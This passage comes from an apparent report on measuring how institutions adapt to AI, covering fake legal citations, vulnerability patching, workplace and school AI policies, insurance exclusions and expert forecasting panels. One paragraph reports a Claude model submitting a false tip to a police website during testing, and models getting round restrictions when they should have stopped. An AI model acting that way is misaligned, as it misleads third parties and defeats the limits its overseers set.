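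How lawyers behave after a fake is discovered seems to affect the penalty. The Fifth Circuit wrote that a more forthcoming answer would probably have led to a lighter penalty, and Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reached a similar conclusion from 100 recent cases. But a lawyer who finds a fake before anyone else does still has a strong reason to keep quiet.

### How long a failure stays hidden

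The judges in *Fletcher* did not question the reply brief until three months after it was filed, even though anyone could have looked up the quotations. Failures may take longer to find when no opponent is looking for them.

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal work. In most of them the model had got round a restriction when it should have stopped. The disclosure came 70 to 100 days after the tip, depending on the day in July. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

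Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police spam filter caught the tip but did not flag where it came from, so discovery depended on Anthropic, which ran the model. Its customers, who have fewer staff to read logs, might never have noticed.

Time to detection is a useful measure because a lengthening delay would mean that mistakes were accumulating unnoticed. The AI Incident Database already shows the gap between each incident and its first news report. Averages of this kind are too short, though, because they leave out incidents that nobody has discovered.

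### Days to attack and days to patch

Software security is the one field that times both sides of the race in the same unit. When a maker discloses a flaw, it usually publishes a patch that removes it. Attackers then try to use the flaw against anyone who has not yet installed the patch. The difference between the two delays measures the adaptation gap:

exposure = days from disclosure until the patch is installed − days from disclosure until the first attack

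Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, has tracked the average time between a patch and the first known attack, and published its figures in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024).

| Period | Average days to first attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |

The last figure depends heavily on Mandiant's decision to leave out 15 extreme values. With them included, the average for 2023 is 47 days. All the averages cover only flaws that somebody attacked, a small minority of those disclosed. VulnCheck, a company that tracks such attacks, also found a shift toward earlier attacks. In the first half of 2025, 32% of newly exploited flaws had been attacked on or before the day of publication, up from 24% in 2024.

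Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack. Mandiant's average time to the first attack was 5 days, which leaves about 50 days in which at least half the vulnerable systems were open. In 2018, when that average was 63 days, organisations patching at the same speed would have fixed half of the flaws before the first attack. The gap seems to have opened because attackers got faster, though the two companies studied different sets of flaws. A directive of November 2021 gave American federal agencies two weeks to fix most newly listed flaws, which was quick at the time but is slow compared with the five-day average.

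Nearly all of this acceleration came before AI agents could break into systems without help. A forecaster who used time to attack as a warning sign would have warned years too early, because of changes that had little to do with AI.

AI is now used on both sides of the race to patch software. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word leaked before the release, and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Within five days of the release, by 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher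 had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation. The emergency measures were expensive for site owners but gave them more time to patch. The exposure formula does not account for that extra time.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which puts the recurrence share, as defined above, close to 100%. The centre published no count of attacks per organisation, so the size of the rise is unclear.

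A hurried patch can break a working system. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, but the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. A count of outages would therefore be hard to interpret as an indicator, because it can rise when defenders speed up as well as when they fall behind.

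Security also has an indicator with a track record of prediction. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes a daily estimate of the chance that attackers will use each known flaw within the next 30 days. In FIRST's own evaluation of the third version, 2.7% of flaws scored 10% or more. Attackers used 65% of that group, which included 63% of all the flaws attacked. The noise-to-signal ratio was therefore about 0.015, compared with 0.25 for the best currency indicator.

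The score does so well partly because the event it predicts is precisely defined, the outcome is known within a month and there are thousands of flaws to learn from. Predictions of AI's effect on institutions have none of these advantages. The score also predicts only the attack, so a hospital cannot use it to judge whether its staff will install the patch in time.

### Boilers and aircraft

The 1852 law that sharply reduced steamboat boiler explosions was a second attempt. Congress had required inspections in 1838, but that law set no test for boilers to pass, required no particular skill of inspectors, and achieved little.

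The steamboat law did not cover factory boilers, which kept exploding for another half century even though the danger was well documented. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915. Invented citations could spread in the same way, since a chatbot will produce one for a medical report or a planning application as readily as for a legal brief, and judges have authority only over the brief.

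Aviation shows how reporting can help. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting scheme and had the space agency NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

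Airlines also count passenger boardings, so the risk of flying can be expressed as a rate. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), put the risk of death at one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell 39-fold, halving about every nine years. Better engines, radar and training contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from incident reporting. A count of deaths alone would have hidden most of the progress, because the number of passengers grew so much over the same period.

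AI could produce a curve like this only if somebody counted its uses. Suppliers know the totals but publish samples at most. People who discover a failure would also need a reason to report it, and lawyers currently have a reason not to. A body independent of the supplier would need access to the logs, which only Anthropic had in the Philadelphia case. And the lessons would have to bind everyone, as a compulsory aircraft modification does, whereas a court order binds only the parties to the case.

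Courts could produce an incident rate for AI sooner than most institutions, because they already receive every filing in one place and could check the citations on arrival. Liu and colleagues tested such checkers on excerpts from real briefs, half of which contained errors the researchers had planted. For every 100 planted errors, an agent built on GPT-5 caught 84 and raised about 120 false alarms. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught 63 and raised about 20. Both models are several releases old, so current ones would probably do better. But real filings contain far fewer errors than these excerpts, which means more false alarms for every fake caught. Free databases also lack some genuine decisions, and when real citations were missing from one such database, a weaker model marked two-thirds of them as fake. A clerk would have to review the flags before anyone accused a litigant. If a court ran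 the check on every filing and published the number of confirmed fakes per thousand, it would have the first incident rate for AI that does not depend on a judge noticing the errors.

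## How workplaces, schools and insurers adjust to AI

Employers, schools and insurers can adjust to AI without waiting for a legislature. What they do is scattered across staff handbooks, school policies and insurance contracts, which hardly anyone collects, so most of the evidence comes from surveys. Some of these surveys allow an estimate of a simple ratio:

ungoverned share = use without a matching rule ÷ all use

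If 40 people in an office use AI and no rule covers what 15 of them do with it, the ungoverned share is 15/40, or 38%. This would be the most direct measure of an adaptation gap if survey respondents knew what rules they worked under.

### Rules at work

In 2024, 70% of American employees told Gallup that their employer had no guidance or policy on using AI, as Den Houter reports in *AI in the Workplace*. Among employees who used AI at least once a year, the figure was 47%. The second figure measures AI use without employer rules, because it counts only users.

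A year later, Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* put AI use at 40% of employees and the share with a policy or guidelines at 30%, unchanged from 2024. It did not report how many AI users had a policy, so the share of users without one could be anywhere from 25%, if everyone with a policy used AI, to 100%, if nobody with a policy did. That share could therefore have halved or doubled since 2024.

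In Gallup surveys, the share of employees who said their employer had communicated a clear plan for AI rose from 15% in 2024 to 22% in 2025 and 26% in August 2026, when 53% used AI. Even if every employee with a plan used AI, about half of users would have lacked one in 2024, 45% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. Employers have been communicating plans more often, but use has grown about as fast. A plan is not quite the same as rules for using AI, though, and a worker could have either without the other.

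Employees may also be unreliable sources on their employers' AI use and policies. Until mid-2025, Gallup offered only yes or no as answers when it asked employees whether their employer had adopted AI, and 44% said yes that May. When Gallup added a "don't know" option, 23% chose it and the share saying yes fell to 37%, according to HR Dive's *Employees Say They're Fuzzy on Their Employers' AI Strategy* (2025). If nearly a quarter of staff don't know whether their employer uses AI, many probably don't know its AI policy either, and surveys of employees will overstate how many firms have no rules. However, a policy that staff don't know about has little effect on how they use AI.

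Surveys of employers have the opposite weakness, because managers may not know what their staff do. Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, has asked firms about employees who use private AI accounts for work (Bitkom, 2024; Bitkom, *Beschäftigte nutzen vermehrt Schatten-KI* ["Employees increasingly use shadow AI"], 2025).

| Share of German firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
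| Private AI use is widespread | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| Private AI use occurs in isolated cases | 7% | 13% | 17% |
| Certain that nobody does it | 51% | 37% | 29% |
| Have rules on using AI | not given | 15% | 23% |

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of firms that knew of private use rose from 17% to 25%, and the share with rules rose from 15% to 23%. Both rose by 8 points, so rules spread but did not catch up. Bitkom's members sell AI tools and it advises employers to provide them, but this interest should not affect the trend much.

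*Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* (2026), a survey of about 1,500 German firms in March and April 2026 by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, makes employers look better prepared than Bitkom's results do. It found that 39% of manufacturers and 22% of firms in the information economy (technology, media and knowledge-intensive services) tolerated generative AI without clear guidelines. Only 8% of manufacturers and 4% of information economy firms banned it, and most of the others provided a tool or explicitly allowed AI. The two surveys probably differ because of their definitions. A firm that buys ChatGPT licences but never says which documents staff may paste in counts as a provider for ZEW and as a firm without rules for Bitkom.

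Training on AI risks has not obviously improved. In a 2024 survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, and the security company CybSafe, 55% of employees using AI at work had received no such training (Forbes, *55% Of Employees Using AI At Work Have No Training*, 2024). A year later, the figure for AI users was 58% (ASIS International, *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*). The rise may mean nothing, because the survey had replaced Canada and New Zealand with Brazil and Mexico. CybSafe also has a commercial interest in the problem. More worryingly, ASIS reported that 43% of workers had put sensitive work information into AI tools without telling their employer.

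### What employers' encouragement does

In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in 2025 and early 2026. In the second round, 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of European workers. Differences in occupation, industry, firm size and demographics statistically accounted for 55% of the average gap. When the researchers also included whether employers encouraged AI use, these factors together accounted for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries and 67% in Britain.

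Among workers whose employer gave them neither tools nor training, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if it did not. Among those given tools but no encouragement or training, 21% used it. Training made no difference after accounting for encouragement and tools. Workers were also more likely to use AI if their firm rewarded performance, promoted on merit and dealt with people who consistently performed poorly. But this link disappeared after the researchers accounted for encouragement, tools and training, which suggests that well-managed firms have higher use because they promote AI, not because ambitious staff find it by themselves.

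These are correlations. Some managers may encourage AI because their staff already use it, and keen users may be more likely to notice encouragement.

The survey also allows a rough estimate of how many employees use AI without support. In the United States, 44% of employees get no encouragement, tools or training, compared with 70% in Italy. If 10% of these employees use AI anyway, they make up about 4% of all employees in the United States and 7% in Italy. Since 43% of American workers and 26% of Italian workers use AI, about 10% of American users and 27% of Italian users would be unsupported. Italy could therefore have a larger share of ungoverned use, even though fewer of its workers use AI. But encouragement without rules also widens the gap between use and governance, as when a manager urges staff to use a chatbot and says nothing about client data.

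### Schools

For *AI Diffusion Gaps* (2026), Campos and Singleton surveyed 1,254 American school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. About 20% said teachers at their school were using generative AI by June 2023, and 90% by June 2025. By then about 64% of schools had given staff some training, but 58% of principals said they had no written policy. At least 48% of schools therefore had teachers using AI but no written policy. Among schools where teachers used AI, the share without a policy was between 53% (48/90) and 64% (58/90).

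Principals had to remember what their teachers were doing up to three and a half years earlier, and 6% reported AI use in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A principal could also answer yes if only a handful of teachers used AI. RAND's survey of teachers, *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*, found that 18% used AI for teaching in autumn 2023. Having a policy may not mean much either, since nearly all the policies deal with cheating, and a rule against cheating doesn't cover whether teachers may upload pupils' records.

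Teacher training on AI has been catching up. RAND found that 23% of school districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2023 and 48% a year later, according to Education Week (2025). The districts' plans implied that nearly three-quarters would have done so by autumn 2025. Student use was also growing quickly. RAND found that the share of students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, according to eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026).

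Campos and Singleton combined policies, training, tools and actual use into an index of how far schools had integrated AI. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils scored lower. District size accounted for about a third of that difference, and spending per pupil explained little more. A small district may have nobody whose job includes writing an AI policy. Private and charter schools scored lower than traditional public schools despite having more freedom to set their own approach. Private schools were also slower to get advanced telecommunications a generation ago, so their lag may be a lasting pattern.

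### Whether a ban counts as adaptation

School districts have also been among the fastest institutions to make formal rules on AI. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. By May, New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy (Mills Rodrigo 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

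New York and Los Angeles both announced new bans in September 2026. New York's moratorium covers student use of generative AI through eighth grade and affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Los Angeles's ban covers all students. New York's lag from ChatGPT's release to a rule is five weeks if its earlier, abandoned block counts, and three years and nine months otherwise.

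The case for banning AI in schools is that a ban buys time while the evidence is poor. Walker (2026) reports in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* that parents who support the movement say schools are experimenting on children with unproven technology. The research gives them some support. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies (3%) that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam without it than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The trial therefore supports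 guardrails at least as well as it supports a ban.

School bans on AI are hard to enforce. Days before classes began, New York City had not said which tools its ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that switching off generative AI across a district is very difficult and may be impossible. Even a perfect block would miss most student use, because students mainly use AI for homework. In Campos and Singleton's survey, 88% of principals said AI never or very rarely replaced ordinary classroom teaching.

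A ban is a rule, so on paper it immediately reduces the ungoverned share to zero. It would be fairer to count a ban as adaptation only if something else also changes, such as pupils using AI less for homework, or schools redesigning assignments and exams for pupils who have a chatbot at home. Researchers could check whether homework use falls by comparing student surveys in New York and Los Angeles with surveys in similar cities without bans.

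### Whether informal adjustment fills the gap

Written rules may be the wrong thing to count, because people adjust long before anyone drafts a policy. The best evidence for this comes from Armstrong and Shah's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), for which their MIT group interviewed managers at more than 20 companies, mostly large and established, between 2023 and 2025. Many of these companies first warned staff off ChatGPT or blocked it. Some then introduced an approved tool because they assumed employees would use chatbots anyway and wanted them to do so safely.

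A timeline of laws would not show how AI spread at an insurance company that the study calls Lambda. In April 2023, executives ordered an internal AI platform and wanted it ready by 1 May, five months after ChatGPT's release. Thousands of employees were soon using it, and their only training was a ten-minute security tutorial. A committee reviewed proposals for larger projects, and about 30 of more than 300 went live.

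Most school principals had no written AI policy, but nearly all had taken some position on student use, with 48% encouraging it within rules and 46% discouraging it without banning it.

But Lambda already had a large data science team, which a small manufacturer lacks. In the ZEW survey, 87% of information-economy firms with at least 100 employees provided AI tools, compared with almost 60% of all firms in that sector. Armstrong and Shah also spoke mostly to managers, who have reason to describe their own response as quick and sensible. In the security survey, 43% of people gave sensitive work information to AI tools without their employer's knowledge, so informal adjustment is not working well everywhere. It is probably real and fast in large firms, and patchy elsewhere. Better evidence would come from asking workers both whether a rule exists and what they do, for example whether they remove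 customers' names before pasting in a document.

### Insurers and professional bodies

Insurers' most visible response to AI has been to refuse cover, rather than raise prices or set conditions. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording that insurers widely use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI dated January 2026, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. With one of these added, an ordinary business liability policy no longer covers injury, property damage or advertising harms arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley wrote its own "absolute" AI exclusion (Jones Day, 2026). Before this, most policies did not mention AI, so a customer could claim under general wording. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are now removing that ambiguity, sometimes by covering AI explicitly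 but more often by excluding it.

The number of customers who have lost cover is unknown. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the ISO exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). In July she told Carrier Management (2026) that she expected rapid adoption, but that nobody yet knew what each insurer would do. The filings are dated and mostly public, so a monthly count would be an easy indicator to compile.

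Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began offering an AI liability policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. There seems to be no public series of prices for such cover, so outsiders can't tell whether prices have moved before or after losses. Insurers' exclusions of AI risks do seem to have come before any very large insured loss from generative AI, so they look like an early signal. But an insurer may exclude a risk because it has no data to price it, not because it expects heavy losses.

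Cyber insurance is the closest comparison with a price record. According to the broker Marsh, American cyber insurance prices more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021, after a surge in ransomware claims. Electricity is a more encouraging case, because fire insurers were writing wiring rules when the first power stations opened, and those rules made buildings safer. Excluding a risk from a policy only moves the cost of losses to the customer, who may or may not become more careful in response.

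Professional bodies acted sooner than the insurers. California's state bar issued guidance on generative AI in November 2023, five months after the fine in *Mata v. Avianca*. In a formal opinion in July 2024, the American Bar Association told lawyers to understand the tools, keep client information confidential and check the output. It also said that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, even if AI makes the work much quicker.

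### Whether the ungoverned share gives warning

Few surveys have asked about rules, plans or training more than once, and the trends they show do not agree.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI users with no clear plan from their employer, at least (Gallup) | 45% (2025) | 51% (2026) | Roughly flat since 2024 |
| AI users with no training on its risks (ASIS International, Forbes) | 55% (2024) | 58% (2025) | Unclear, as the countries changed |
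| German firms without AI rules (Bitkom) | 85% (2024) | 77% (2025) | Falling, but private use rose |
| American school districts that had not trained teachers (Education Week) | 77% (2023) | 52% (2024) | Falling |

The first two rows are shares of users, and neither measures rules. The other two count every firm or district, including any where nobody uses AI. On this evidence, the gap is narrowing when measured across institutions and holding steady when measured across users, which could happen if AI use is growing fastest in places that have not yet written rules.

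None of these surveys has followed the same firms or schools to see whether those without rules later had more incidents or losses. The legal profession offers a rough test, in which the ungoverned share was a poor predictor. From July 2024 American lawyers had national guidance on AI on top of their existing duties to the court, so the ungoverned share among them was close to zero. A forecaster relying on that share would have expected cases of invented material to fall, but by Langham's count, American cases involving a lawyer rose at least fivefold between 2024 and 2025.

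This ratio doesn't distinguish rules people follow from rules they ignore. A better numerator would be the number of uses in which nobody took the step the rule calls for, such as checking a citation, but counting those requires an audit instead of a survey.

Many insurers already ask business customers about their computer security before selling them cyber cover. If they also asked about written AI rules at each renewal, they could compare the answers with later claims and learn within a few years whether firms without such rules lose more money.

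## Forecasting panels and their record on AI adoption

A survey can show how far rules lag behind use today. For earlier warning, a government can ask knowledgeable people what they expect and check their answers later. The United States tried this in 1937 under William Ogburn, and researchers now do it for AI every month.

### The 1937 forecast

Ogburn chaired the committee behind *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), which tried to identify the inventions that might change American life over the next 10 to 25 years. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) calls the report the first exercise in technological forecasting.

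Ogburn thought forecasts could help because inventions spread slowly. The committee examined 19 inventions, introduced between 1888 and 1913, that had been voted the most useful. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper article of the time, gives an average of 24 years from the first working model or patent to the first practical use, another 14 to commercial success and 12 more to important use, or 50 years in all. Ogburn concluded that this was slow enough "to permit time for study and planning". But the average covers only successful inventions, so planners could not use it to estimate how many promising ones would fail.

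The committee recommended 13 inventions for immediate study. By a rough count, seven became important: television, air conditioning, plastics, synthetic rubber, artificial fibres, the photoelectric cell and the mechanical cotton picker. Prefabricated houses, car trailers, petrol made from coal, steep-flight aircraft and crops grown in trays mattered much less, and offices did not widely adopt fax machines until the 1980s. The list did not include antibiotics, computers, jet engines or nuclear energy, all of which arrived within about a decade.

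The cotton picker was probably the committee's best choice. The committee asked whether displaced farm workers from the South would flood northern and western cities, and whether governments would plan in time. By about 1970, machines picked nearly all American cotton and millions of Black Southerners had moved away, although many had left for wartime jobs before the machines were common. But the committee's question had no date or number, so nobody could have said when the warning had come true.

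*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts did little better than anyone else. People also predicted the effects of technologies significantly less well than the technologies themselves, which suggests that an adaptation gap would be hard to forecast.

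Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed a 1967 list of 100 likely innovations. Fewer than half of the forecasts were right overall, but about 80% of those in computing and communication were. Bryce Space and Technology found that technology forecasts were less accurate beyond ten years and more accurate when they used quantitative information. Forecasters should therefore do best on numerical questions about computing with deadlines a few years away.

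### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to ask forecasting questions on topics such as AI adoption. According to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, its members include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists and 60 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

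Each monthly survey has five or six questions. For a quantity such as AI's share of electricity use, panelists usually give three numbers, which they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, respectively. They also explain their reasoning. The typical expert spends 44 minutes and earns about $167 per survey.

Accurate panelists can win prizes under a proper scoring rule, which rewards people for reporting what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score:

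score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises their expected score to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

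The people who joined the panel differed from those invited. About 28% of those who joined had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed.

Questions about AI's effects are hard to settle, so LEAP sometimes uses its own members as the judges. In one early question, panelists forecast what share of the panel would describe AI progress in 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The share expected to say "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress, because someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect a fifth of their colleagues to call it rapid. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*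 pointed out the confusion, and the institute corrected its text.

### Work hours assisted by AI

LEAP's most useful adoption question is what share of American work hours generative AI will assist. The answer will come from a future version of the St. Louis Fed's study, or from a similar study chosen by experts the institute appoints. The median expert forecast 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030.

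According to FRED Blog, the measured share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. That is an increase of about 1.26 percentage points a year, or 28% annual growth. The table extends both trends to the fourth quarters of 2027 and 2030.

| Year | Median expert | Same points per year | Same percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 2030 | 18% | 12.0% | 19.0% |

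The 2027 forecast is close to the straight-line trend, while the 2030 forecast depends on growth continuing to compound. Both are still plausible. The 2025 forecast was too low, since the measured share had already passed 4% before the panel began and then trended upward.

However, the survey showed the panelists a baseline of 2%, since revised, from an early version of the St. Louis Fed's research. The median expert thus expected the share to grow ninefold by 2030. A later version of the research gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Starting from that midpoint, an expert who thought in multiples would have forecast about 37% for 2030, while one who thought in added percentage points would have forecast about 20%. Likewise, the panelists' 4% forecast for 2025 meant they expected the share to double from 2%, even though 4% is close to the revised midpoint.

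Experts also disagree about 2030. A quarter of them forecast 9% or less, and a quarter forecast 30% or more. The median member of the public forecast 10%. When Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' answers with their stated uncertainty, the middle half of the distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, a range too wide to be much help to a ministry planning a training budget. For 2027, a small prediction market, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, gave a 52% chance that the share would be below 10%, which suggests a median slightly higher than the experts' 8%.

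The panel has also forecast how much chatbot users would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, which is closer to a measure of dependence. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast an average of about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly. Similar experiments in 2019 put the value of search engines at $17,530 a year, about three times the annualized 2026 figure for AI. This measure resembles the value of lost load for electricity and would be worth tracking every year. But a few heavy users would dominate the average, and the method suits consumers better than firms.

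### What the panels got right and wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for LEAP's questions on adoption, regulation or incidents. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions with known answers from an earlier tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule.

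These forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. But they overestimated progress in green technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. These results may mean that forecasters underestimate what software can do and overestimate how fast expensive equipment spreads. With so few questions this is only a guess, but it would matter for AI, since a chatbot spreads like software and a rebuilt hospital system spreads more like equipment.

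LEAP's experts have made similar mistakes about capability. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert forecast a best score of 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, but the forecast was still far too low.

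The best evidence on regulation comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that closed on 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's best models, forcing the company to withdraw them. The institute fairly decided that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Soon afterwards OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, a kind of intervention that a question about formal restrictions is poorly suited to measure.

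In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, experts thought there was a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 15% by then. It could therefore take decades to learn whether the forecast was right.

Forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI can be checked much sooner. Losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and experts expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Extending the growth since 2022 gives about $27 billion, so a result close to that would not show which scenario was unfolding.

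The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the following year and later grades them. By its count, 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong, which is a score of 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. In an analysis of the reports up to 2024, predictions about adoption, products and company behaviour scored 75%, and those about governments and deals did worse. This fits the idea that adoption is easier to predict than institutions' response to it. But the same people chose, made and graded the predictions, and they gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell how hard the successful ones were.

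### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three scenarios for 2030 and asked 69 economists, along with AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, to forecast AI's progress and its effects on the American economy.

- In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
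- In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all such jobs that take five days.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents.

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The researchers told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that rules, habits or technical problems might delay its use.

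On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to the moderate or rapid scenario. Yet their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, only slightly above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run. Even in the rapid scenario, they forecast growth of 3.5%. Growing at 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy about 21% larger after 20 years, but it is still far below the explosive growth that some economic models predict when machines can do nearly all work.

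The economists' explanations included the slow adoption of earlier technologies, an ageing population, policy responses and shortages of infrastructure. The history of factory electrification supports their point about slow adoption, but their forecast for the rapid scenario is harder to accept. If AI could do most work as cheaply and reliably as people, growth of 3.5% would mean that firms left very large savings unused for years. This could happen where law or custom requires a person, or where the tasks that still need people limit output. The economists were also much less certain about this scenario than about the economy in general.

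Karger and colleagues separated the disagreement in experts' long-run forecasts into differences over how fast AI will progress and differences over what capable AI would do to the economy. The second accounted for more of the disagreement. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore leave most of it in place, and evidence on how quickly organisations use those abilities would be more valuable than such forecasts.

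### Do institutions set the speed?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a better model changes little until people build products with it, and that organisations then have to adjust their procedures, training and legal responsibilities. Narayanan also co-wrote the LEAP paper. They also argue that where mistakes are dangerous, people learn how far to trust a system only by using it cautiously on real cases, and a cleverer model cannot speed this up much. Self-driving cars, for example, performed impressively in demonstrations many years before companies could carry passengers without a driver. On this view, people can adopt a chatbot quickly while the changes that matter take decades.

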